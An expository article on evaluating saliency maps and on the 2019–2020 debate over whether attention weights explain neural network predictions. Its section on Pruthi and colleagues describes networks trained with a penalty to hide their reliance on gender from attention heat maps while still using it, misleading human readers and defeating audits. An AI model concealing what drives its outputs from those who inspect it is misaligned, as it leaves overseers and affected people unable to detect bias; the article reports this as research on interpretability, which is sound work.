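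ROAR can also give a faithful map a poor score, because it measures the accuracy of a retrained network. Suppose that two pixels are always identical and the original network uses only one of them. A faithful map marks that pixel, but deleting it does not lower the retrained network's accuracy, because that network can learn to use the copy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one whose map they are testing, and they delete different fractions of the pixels partly to detect such redundancy.

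Their own demonstration shows that the two questions can have very different answers. They generated data with 16 features, of which four contain the signal and all 16 contain a shared noise term. When they deleted the 12 features without signal and did not retrain, the accuracy of a linear model soon collapsed. They treat this drop as misleading, because a retrained model lost no accuracy until they began to delete the other four. But the original model uses the 12 features to subtract the shared noise, so it does depend on them. A retrained model can instead cancel the noise using the four that remain.

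Deleting pixels without retraining keeps the original network, but the result then depends on what replaces them. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, ranked more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and varied only the fill-in value, using zeros, the mean colour, noise, shuffled pixels and other replacements. The ranking changed so much that a researcher could choose a fill-in to favour a particular method.

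The same thing happens in a linear model such as S = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5). Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 3, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so x₂ seems more important. Gradient times input, which is (3, 5), gives the same order. Adding a small amount ξ to x₁ instead changes the score by 3ξ, and adding it to x₂ changes the score by ξ, so x₁ seems more important, in agreement with the gradient (3, 1). Picard and colleagues derive for linear models in general that setting inputs to zero favours gradient times input and integrated gradients, while adding noise favours the gradient and SmoothGrad.

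None of the usual fill-ins both removed the information and left an image that the network would process normally. The network usually predicted some class with confidence even when the image was entirely fill-in. Researchers also use the reverse test, which starts from an all-fill-in image and inserts the highest-scoring pixels first. Its rankings are steadier, but 80% of the score comes from images far from the training data. Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate fill-in for each network, and report that this improves the trade-off but does not remove it.

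### Why attributions that add up can still mislead

People often use attributions to ask what would happen if one input changed a little. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher credit score would help, and a developer may ask whether a watermark affects a diagnosis. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a large group of attribution methods cannot in general answer such questions better than random guessing.

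The theorem applies to complete methods, whose attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. The methods must also be linear in the sense that, if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the others. The baseline must lie outside the small range of changes in question, as a black image normally does. The set of possible models must include piecewise linear functions with many different shapes, which is true of ReLU networks of reasonable size.

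Four tiny networks, each with one input, show how the result arises. The baseline is 0 and the input is x = 2, so the attribution must equal S(2) − S(0) by completeness.

| Network | S(0) | S(2) | Attribution | Effect of a small increase in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 2 | 2 | output rises |
| 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | none |
| 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | output falls |
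| ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | output rises |

An attribution of 2 is compatible with a rise, a fall or no change, and an attribution of 0 does not mean that the input has no effect. Suppose a user who sees an attribution of 2 guesses "rises" with probability p and "falls" otherwise. The guess is right with probability p for the first network and 1 − p for the third. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the attribution. Linearity extends the example to many inputs, because adding functions of other inputs does not change the attribution of this one.

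The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every model in the class, and trained networks may behave better than these examples. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average performance, calculating it for a family of polynomial models and measuring it in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets. The methods could fail on average too, and they were often less reliable than the plain gradient.

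The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. Its values for the four networks are 1, 0, −1 and 1, which correctly give the effect of a very small change but cannot be trusted for larger changes. Most attribution methods also work for linear models, where the effect of an input is the same everywhere.

For other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and recording the model's output. Running the third network at x = 2.1 gives 1.9, which directly shows that the output is lower there. To test whether a watermark affects a model, a developer can add it to many X-rays and compare the predictions before and after. This method requires a precise question, and the developer has to suspect the watermark first.

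### Where maps have helped

A saliency map can help a developer decide what to test, even if it cannot prove what the model relies on. In the planted-cue tests, several methods usually found a single relevant object on a plain background. A developer could remove the object the map marks and see whether the prediction changes.

Maps can also give a rough location when nobody has drawn outlines, which take radiologists a lot of time to draw. For pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.519, not far below the 0.596 of the network trained on boxes, although the classifier behind the map was trained without any. Where outlines exist, Arun and colleagues recommend training a network on them.

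The clearest measured benefit comes from scans of people with multiple sclerosis, a disease that leaves many small lesions in the brain. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* describes maps for individual lesions, based on SmoothGrad and a variant of GradCAM. It cites work by Spagnolo and colleagues in which features computed from saliency maps raised the share of detected lesions that were real and improved a score that counts both false alarms and missed lesions. The maps served as extra data for detecting lesions, so the benefit did not depend on anyone accepting them as explanations.

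## "Attention is not Explanation": the experiments of 2019

An attention weight does not necessarily measure how much the word at its position matters, even though the network uses the weight in every prediction. Attention weights do seem to avoid some of the problems with saliency maps, because the network computes them itself and nobody has to choose a baseline or alter the backward pass.

Jain and Wallace tested two properties they expected of attention weights that faithfully explain predictions. The weights should correlate with other measures of each word's importance. Changing the weights should also change the prediction, since otherwise a different heat map (the text coloured by attention weight) would explain the same prediction equally well. They found that neither property held consistently for networks with a BiLSTM encoder.

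### The tasks and the encoders

In seven of their datasets, the network has to choose between two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, posts about baseball and hockey, or hospital discharge summaries with and without the code for diabetes. In the question-answering tasks, it has to find an answer in a news article or a short artificial story. In natural language inference, it has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Average text length ranges from 8 words in the simplest stories to 2,188 in the summaries of patients with anaemia.

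For comparison, Jain and Wallace also trained networks with a much simpler encoder, which computes each hidden state from a single word. Attention then averages these states as usual, so the network ignores word order. It classified texts about as well as the BiLSTM did but was much worse at answering questions.

### Comparing attention with gradients and deleted words

The first experiment compared attention weights with two other measures of each word's importance. One was the size of the gradient of the output with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was the leave-one-out change, which is how much the output changes when the word is removed, measured by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities). For example, if removing a word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.7 and raises that of "negative"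 from 0.1 to 0.3, the distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2.

To compare two rankings of the same words, they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of words:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

| Word | Attention weight | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| truly | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| dreadful | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In this made-up example, both measures rank "truly" and "dreadful" above "film", but in opposite orders. Two of the three pairs of words are in the same order under both measures and one is reversed, so τ = (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that 70% of the pairs are in the same order.

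The next table gives the average τ between attention weights and each measure. Where there are two numbers, they are for the two classes.

| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, sentences from film reviews | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDB, whole film reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
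| AG News, world or business | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Discharge summaries, diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| CNN, questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The correlation averaged only 0.37 for IMDB reviews, although it was statistically significant for practically every one. Long texts contain enough words for even a weak correlation to be statistically significant.

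It is hard to say what a τ of 0.4 means for an explanation, because Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally. Suppose that only two words in a 20-word sentence matter, and that attention and the gradient both rank those two first, in the same order, but rank the other 18 in unrelated orders. Of the 190 pairs, 37 include at least one important word, and all of these agree. Among the other 153, agreements and disagreements cancel out on average, so τ is about 37/190, or 0.19. A heat map of this sentence would highlight the right words despite the low τ.

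Jain and Wallace acknowledge this problem and reply with two comparisons. Gradients and leave-one-out changes correlated with each other more strongly than attention did with either, by more than 0.2 on average, except on the inference dataset. Attention also correlated with leave-one-out changes more strongly in the averaging encoder than in the BiLSTM, by about 0.375. If unimportant words alone explained the weak correlations for BiLSTM attention, they should have lowered these other correlations too. The comparisons make it likely that BiLSTM attention differs from the other measures, but, as Jain and Wallace concede, they do not show whether the measures agree on the few most important words.

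### Shuffling the weights

In the second experiment, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the attention weights among positions and left the hidden states unchanged. They did this 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. Shuffling nearly equal weights would change little in any network, so they plotted the change against the largest weight in the text. In many texts, the output barely changed even though one word had a large weight.

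In one example, a reviewer had thought about leaving the cinema and called the film a waste of time. The network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the heat map emphasized "waste". Shuffling the attention weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

### Searching for a different heat map with the same prediction

Random shuffling finds only some of the possible alternatives. In the third experiment, Jain and Wallace searched for weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering, where there are more possible answers. They measured the difference between the old weights α and the new weights α′ by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

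JSD(α, α′) = ½ Σₜ αₜ ln(αₜ/mₜ) + ½ Σₜ α′ₜ ln(α′ₜ/mₜ), with mₜ = (αₜ + α′ₜ)/2

If the two sets of weights are identical, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. If no position has positive weight in both sets, m is half of α wherever α is positive, and likewise for α′. Every ratio is then 2, so the divergence reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, however long the text is. For example, moving from weights (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8) gives a divergence of 0.19, and moving from (1, 0) to (0, 1) gives 0.69.

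The search adjusted several alternative sets of weights in small steps, pushing them away from the original and from one another, with a heavy penalty for changing the output too much. For many texts, it found weights with a divergence close to 0.69. The search was somewhat less successful when one word had most of the original weight, but it still succeeded on some of these texts in every dataset.

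In the film review, the new weights emphasized "was" instead of "waste", and the prediction was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so either heat map misleads a reader who takes it as the explanation.

But a tolerance of 0.01 is loose for such a confident prediction. The network computes its probability from a score z as 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A score of −4.6 gives 0.01 and a score of −3.9 gives 0.02, so any score below −3.9 would count as an unchanged prediction. The new weights might therefore have changed the score noticeably without changing the probability much.

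Another of their examples is a two-sentence story in which John and then Sandra travel to the garden, with the question "Where is Sandra?" *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes the original weights as emphasizing the word "garden" in Sandra's sentence and the altered weights as emphasizing it in John's. The output changed by only 0.003. This is weak evidence, because both sentences contain the correct answer and a network that relied heavily on attention could answer "garden" either way.

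The main exception was the diabetes data. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a great deal, and the search found no very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words reliably indicate diabetes, and that the prediction drops when the network gives them too little weight. Summaries without the diabetes code contain no such words, and for these, very different weights gave the same output.

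Kendall's τ is a poor measure of how much attention matters to a prediction. Attention clearly mattered more in these positive cases than in the negative ones, yet its average correlation with the gradient was lower (0.38 versus 0.47). A diabetes summary has 1,858 words on average, so a few decisive words hardly affect τ.

### Why the weights can matter so little

Jain and Wallace suspect that the cause is the encoder, because a BiLSTM mixes information from the other words into each hidden state.

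The formula for the gradient shows why this matters. Let θ be the weights of the last layer, which turns the average of the hidden states into a score. In the averaging encoder, hₜ depends only on word t, so the gradient of the score with respect to that word is

αₜ · (θ · ∂hₜ/∂xₜ)

The attention weight is a factor in this gradient, which makes a high correlation between them almost inevitable. In a BiLSTM, word t can influence the hidden states at all positions s, so the gradient is

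Σₛ αₛ · (θ · ∂hₛ/∂xₜ)

αₜ is one of many weights in the sum, so a word can have a large effect through other positions even if its own weight is close to zero.

Suppose a text contains only "was" and "dreadful", with attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1. On its own, "was" adds 0 to the evidence for a negative review and "dreadful" adds 1. Now suppose the encoder mixes the words, so that the hidden state at "was" is 20% "was" and 80% "dreadful", and the hidden state at "dreadful" is 10% "was" and 90% "dreadful".

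| Encoder | Output with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Output after swapping the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the words separate | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mixes the words | 0.81 | 0.89 |

With the mixing encoder, "dreadful" produces the whole output even though its position has an attention weight of only 0.1. Swapping the weights changes little, because both hidden states contain nearly the same information. Mixing could therefore explain both the weak correlations and the small effect of shuffling.

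### The limits that Jain and Wallace state

Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients or leave-one-out changes as the correct measure of importance, and they admit that how strongly attention should correlate with them is subjective. They tested only a few forms of attention, mostly with recurrent encoders, and did not test tasks with structured outputs, such as translation.

Jain and Wallace's search proves that other heat maps with the same prediction exist, but the network's own attention layer might be unlikely to produce them. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) develops this objection. A prediction can also have several good explanations. Jain and Wallace think a model should then highlight all of them, but they accept that others might be satisfied with one sufficient explanation.

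The paper's title is broader than these results. Jain and Wallace are more cautious in the discussion, where they call the ability of attention to explain predictions "at best, questionable", especially with a complex encoder. That fits their evidence better, since the weights agreed much more closely with the other measures when they used the averaging encoder.

### Removing weights until the decision flips

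In an independent study, *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights identify the hidden states that matter most to the layers after attention. This is a lower standard than identifying the important words. The encoder mixes information between words before attention is applied, so that mixing cannot explain a failure on this test.

To remove a hidden state, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the others so that they added up to 1. In the earlier example, "the film was truly dreadful", the last position had a weight of 0.730 and the weighted average was 0.74. Without that position, the average falls to 0.32. If the network calls a review negative whenever the average is above 0.5, removing this position flips its decision.

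Serrano and Smith trained 24 networks to classify questions into ten topics (Yahoo Answers) or reviews by rating (IMDB, Amazon and Yelp). Half of the networks used attention over all the words in a text. The other half were hierarchical, with attention first over the words in each sentence and then over the sentences. Each network had a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder (which mixes only neighbouring positions) or no encoder. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer of each network.

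First they removed the position with the highest weight and, separately, another position chosen at random. The table gives the results for hierarchical networks with a recurrent encoder, as percentages of the test texts.

| Dataset | Only the highest weight flips the decision | Only the random one does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
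| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

In 74 to 90% of the cases where exactly one of the two removals flipped the decision, it was the removal of the highest weight, so the weights do contain information about importance. But removing the most heavily weighted sentence usually didn't change the decision, even though these networks typically weighted ten or fewer sentences. This is probably partly because the text is redundant. A question about sport may mention it in several sentences, any one of which is enough to identify the topic.

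Next, Serrano and Smith removed positions in ranked order until the model's decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared four rankings: random order, attention weight, the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight.

A made-up example with three positions shows how the rankings can differ. The network outputs "positive" if the weighted average of the hidden states is above zero.

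| Position | Attention weight | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 |

The average is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the answer is "positive". Removing A first, because it has the most attention, raises the average to 0.8, and the answer flips only when B is removed as well. The gradient with respect to each attention weight is proportional to the hidden state, so B ranks first by gradient. Removing B alone lowers the average to −0.29, which flips the answer.

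Removal in order of attention often flipped the decision sooner than removal in random order, but ordering by gradient usually flipped it sooner still. In 10 of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

The gradient has an advantage in this test because it is computed from the decision that the test is meant to change, whereas an attention weight doesn't show whether a hidden state supports or opposes that decision. Even so, in 14 of the 24 networks, removing only the top position flipped the decision less often when positions were ranked by gradient than when they were ranked by attention. When they were ranked by the product of gradient and attention weight, removing the top position flipped the decision more often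 than with attention alone in all 24 networks.

None of the rankings reliably gave short explanations. For several combinations of network, dataset and ranking, the predicted class of at least half the texts did not change until all or nearly all positions were removed. When attention covers hundreds of words, an explanation that lists all or nearly all of them is of little use to a reader, even if it is correct.

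The encoder made a large difference here too, which supports Jain and Wallace's proposed explanation. Decisions flipped sooner with a convolutional encoder than with a recurrent one, and soonest with none. In the hierarchical networks for IMDB, removing the highest weight flipped 14.4% of decisions with a recurrent encoder and 41.4% without an encoder. Without an encoder, ranking positions by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. Leaving out the recurrent encoder lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points, depending on the network and dataset.

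Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". They limited their claim to text classification and defined importance strictly, as the power to change the predicted class. In the decision-flip tests, a hidden state that only makes the network less certain does not count as important.

### Similar tests on language models

Neither paper tested transformers, the networks behind today's language models, which have many attention layers, each with several sets of weights. Two preprints from 2026 apply related tests to small transformers.

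In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax, expecting these words to help the model retain context. This increased the average attention to them by 16 to 24% but did not improve the predictions of GPT-2 or a LLaMA model with about one billion parameters. A larger LLaMA model may have become worse, and the effects on a fourth model, OPT, roughly cancelled out. These results agree with the shuffling experiment of 2019, although Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only for words five positions back and looked for effects on predictions at distances of 40 to 90.

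In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested seven language models on four tasks. They kept the 20% of words with the highest attention and checked how often these preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. For one Llama model on an inference task, the high-attention words did better than the random sets 86.4% of the time with the other words deleted, but only 42.6% of the time with the other words replaced by words from other texts. The result of testing attention can therefore depend on how the other words are removed, much as the ranking of saliency methods depends on what replaces deleted pixels.

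In their tests on sentences from film reviews, with the other words deleted, attention did better than the gradient in all seven models. The gradient often gave its highest scores to words such as "a" instead of "gorgeous". If gradients were similarly unreliable in the recurrent networks studied in 2019, their low correlation with attention would be weaker evidence against attention than it first appeared.

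## The replies on attention and the dispute over what counts as an explanation

Jain and Wallace had found other heat maps that led to the same predictions, but no network had produced them itself. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter based their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, on this point. They found the correlation experiments convincing and objected only to the experiments with altered attention weights.

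### Two objections to the altered weights

A layer of the network computes attention weights from the hidden states, and training adjusts that layer together with the encoder and the output layer. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from this layer and searched for new ones separately for each text, so there may be no single network that would produce all of them. The search also had a lot of freedom, because an average IMDb review has 179 words, which gives 179 adjustable numbers to reproduce a single output. Random shuffling had changed the predictions much more for questions about CNN articles, where the output is more complex.

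Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that a prediction can have more than one explanation. A review may contain several words that would each justify the label "positive", and a heat map that marks some of them isn't wrong just because another map could mark the rest. This answers the demand for a unique heat map but not the shuffling experiment, because if almost any weights give the same output, a high weight is poor evidence that the output depended on that position.

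### Whether the network needs its attention weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and applied them to BiLSTM networks on six of the original datasets. They first trained networks that gave every position the same weight. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1.

| Dataset | Trained attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
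| Anaemia, chronic or acute | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

On the two news datasets, learned attention weights performed barely better than uniform ones, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept SST as a borderline case. Their test has the same weakness as ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test for saliency maps, because it compares two different networks. The original network may rely on its attention weights even if another network does equally well with uniform ones.

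Next they trained the normal network eight more times from different random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary anyway. For patients without the diabetes code, the weights differed widely between these networks, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there are less surprising. On SST the weights hardly varied, so Jain and Wallace's altered weights went beyond ordinary variation.

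### Trained weights as a guide for a simpler network

In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter took attention weights from a trained BiLSTM and imposed them on a network that processes each word on its own. If the weights are arbitrary, they should not help this simpler network. The last row of the table uses weights from a BiLSTM they had trained to attend to other words.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
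|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Normal BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| BiLSTM trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The normal BiLSTM's weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned for itself. The adversarial weights did much worse on three datasets but not on anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this exception to the large share of positive cases and to a few telltale words, which kept the adversarial weights closer to the normal ones. Bad weights also have less room to lower the score on anaemia, because calling every patient positive would give an F1 of about 0.78 there but only 0.33 on diabetes.

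The result is good evidence that ordinary attention gives more weight to words that are informative by themselves, but weaker evidence about faithfulness. If the encoder has moved information about "dreadful" into the hidden state for "was", a high weight on "was" helps the BiLSTM but not a network that sees only the word itself. The adversarial weights can therefore be poor guides for that other network and still correctly reflect which hidden states their own network used.

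### An adversary trained as a whole network

The fourth test repairs the flaw in the original search. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network, a, to give the same outputs as the original network b with different attention weights. For each text, training minimizes

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

TVD is the total variation distance between the outputs ŷ. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is Σₜ αₐₜ ln(αₐₜ/α_bₜ), which grows as the two sets of attention weights move apart. A larger λ puts more emphasis on making the weights differ and less on keeping the outputs equal. The network has to do both for all texts with a single set of parameters.

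Such networks exist for all four datasets. The table shows the best-performing ones among those whose attention weights differed from the original weights by an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of more than 0.4. The maximum possible divergence is about 0.69.

| Dataset | Original F1 | Adversary's F1 | Output distance | Attention divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
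| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasize that these alternatives are less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. In one IMDb example, the original search put all the attention weight on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary gave several words more than 0.1 each.

The full results in their appendix are more favourable to Jain and Wallace. With a larger λ, the divergence on IMDb rises to 0.615, while the adversary's F1 stays at 0.905 and its outputs differ from the original model's by only 0.022. A single network can therefore classify film reviews just as well with almost entirely different attention. On diabetes, F1 falls from 0.775 to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646, so attention is harder to change there without hurting performance.

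Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, repeated the adversary test but drew few conclusions from it. An adversary that has to copy the original network's outputs must also copy its mistakes, which pushes it to rely on the same patterns in the text and so to produce similar attention. The test may therefore make alternatives look rarer than they are. High divergence is also ambiguous, because the adversary may be attending to other relevant words rather than to irrelevant ones.

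### Which claims stand

Part of the dispute is about the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some researchers ask only for a plausible account of a decision. Under that definition, an explanation can stand even if other heat maps exist, but researchers have to test whether people find the heat maps convincing, and neither paper did. Under the stricter definition, which requires faithfulness, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that Jain and Wallace's demand makes sense. They also say that the adversaries should make anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention more cautious.

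The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace were right that very different attention weights can accompany the same predictions, and the trained adversaries are better evidence of this than the original search. But they exaggerated how easily this happens, especially on the diabetes task. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that ordinary training does not produce arbitrary weights, but not that the weights are faithful. The double negative in their title means only that the case against attention remained unproven.

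Both sides accepted the correlation results, but these have since become somewhat less convincing, because when attention and gradients disagree, either could be wrong. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) cites a 2021 argument by Neely and colleagues that agreement between explanation methods should not count as a test unless a proper ground truth is available.

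Attention did better on a different measure. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) grouped hidden states by the rank of their attention weights. The first group held the state with the highest weight in each text, the second group held the state with the second-highest weight, and so on. They then estimated the mutual information between each group and the network's output, which is how much the states reveal about the output. With a BiLSTM and additive attention (which uses tanh in its score formula), groups with higher weights consistently tended to contain more information. The order became unreliable when the weights were nearly equal.

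This fits Serrano and Smith's finding that attention is a noisy guide to important hidden states. But Wen and colleagues measured averages over many texts, which are weak evidence about a single heat map, and a state can contain information about the output without having caused it. They also examined hidden states rather than words. Because the encoder mixes information from different words into each state, reading a heat map as a list of important words remains a problem.

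Tutek and Šnajder tried to reduce that mixing. Training a classifier does not require the hidden state at "dreadful" to retain the word "dreadful", so they added such requirements. One version attaches the word's vector to its hidden state. Another penalizes the squared distance between the two, and a third also trains the network to guess masked words. They conclude that these changes make attention more credible as a faithful explanation. However, they define a faithful heat map as one that favours words a human reader would consider relevant, which is closer to plausibility. If a network classified reviews by an irrelevant name, a heat map that correctly marked the name would not be faithful by their definition.

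### Networks trained to hide what they use

The adversaries so far only had to attend to something else. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks to hide particular words from the heat map while continuing to use them. They made a list of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = −λ · ln(1 − total attention on forbidden words)

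With 90% of the attention on forbidden words, the penalty is −λ ln 0.1, or 2.3λ. With 1% it is only 0.01λ.

In one task, the network had to decide whether a short biography described a surgeon or another physician. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to encourage the network to rely on gender, and then forbade words such as "she" and "Mr". In the second task, the forbidden pronouns alone determined the answer. In the third, they added a neutral Wikipedia sentence to each film review and forbade the entire review. In the last, which used reference letters, they forbade the student's rank and percentile. The table gives results, in percent, for BiLSTM networks with λ = 1.

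| Task | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Normal accuracy | Normal attention on them | Accuracy after hiding | Attention after hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.7 | under 0.01 |
| Gender | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | under 0.000001 |
| Review plus neutral sentence | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 61.0 | 0.07 |
| Reference letters | 74.7 | 77.5 | 4.9 | 74.2 | under 0.01 |

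On the first two tasks, the attention weights showed no sign of the network's use of gender, and its accuracy did not fall. The network lost much of its accuracy on the reviews and was no more accurate on the letters than a network without the forbidden words. BERT, a larger transformer model, succeeded on all four tasks. Its accuracy on the reviews was 90.2%, although its highest attention to the review fell from 96.2% to less than 0.001%.

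Pruthi and colleagues then showed heat maps from the physician task to three graduate students who did not know about the research. Each student saw 50 biographies for each of three networks: one trained normally, one trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, and one trained to hide gender. All three networks were about 96% accurate and relied on gender.

| Network | Predictions that students thought gender had influenced | Trust in the heat maps, from 1 to 4 |
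|---|---|---|
| Normal | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary | 0% | 1.00 |
| Trained to hide gender | 0% | 2.67 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary usually put all its attention on one uninformative word, and the students did not believe that explanation. The network trained to hide its use of gender still highlighted words such as "medicine", so its heat maps looked reasonable. Only three readers judged them, although they agreed almost perfectly. They found the heat maps nearly as plausible as the original ones, even though the maps left out gender, which the experimenters knew was influencing the predictions.

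The networks used the forbidden words while giving them little attention in at least two ways. In the BiLSTM, the encoder passed information from these words to neighbouring positions before attention was applied. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero, this network still identified more than 99% of genders correctly. A simpler network that applied attention directly to the word vectors fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead lengthened the vectors of the forbidden words. A vector of length 100 with an attention weight of 0.01 contributes as much as a vector of length 2 with a weight of 0.5.

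The same was true of translation, even though attention there is supposed to show which source word corresponds to each new word. Pruthi and colleagues trained English-to-German networks to avoid attending to the corresponding words. Attention on those words fell from 20.6% to 7.0%, while BLEU, a score for translation quality, fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. Reducing the attention further, to 1.1%, lowered BLEU to 20.6, still above the 18.5 of a network with uniform attention.

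The misleading attention weights in these experiments came from the added penalty, so the experiments do not show that ordinary training produces them. But a company that controls its own training could add the same penalty, so attention cannot be used to audit it. A regulator who sees no attention on "she" cannot conclude that the network ignores gender. Changing the pronouns and comparing the predictions would be a better test.

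### The proposal to use input saliency instead

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone should prefer attention for finding the input words that mattered most to a prediction. That is the goal in most of the papers they discuss, and the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Researchers designed saliency methods for this goal. A gradient takes into account the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step, after the encoder has mixed the words. Computing the gradient takes only one backward pass and about one line of code. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients instead.

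They also question whether text classification was the right test, citing Vashishth and colleagues, who found that attention matters much less in classification than in tasks with two texts, such as translation. The translation results of Pruthi and colleagues are consistent with this: uniform attention lowered the score by almost six BLEU points. But attention can be important to performance without its weights being good explanations. Bastings and Filippova report that even in translation, saliency methods matched words between languages better than attention did.

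Grimsley and colleagues argued in 2020 that attention cannot be a causal explanation, because nobody can change it while keeping everything else in the network constant. This seems too strong for the networks in the original dispute, because Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed, and the result was informative.

The problem with the proposal is that a method designed for a goal may not achieve it, as the tests of 2017 and 2018 had shown for several saliency methods. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some saliency methods are unreliable, that deleting words creates unnatural inputs, and that a list of word scores explains a deep network only in a narrow sense, and they endorse no particular method. Their argument shows that there is no special reason to treat attention as the explanation, but developers still have to check whether a given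 saliency method works on their model.

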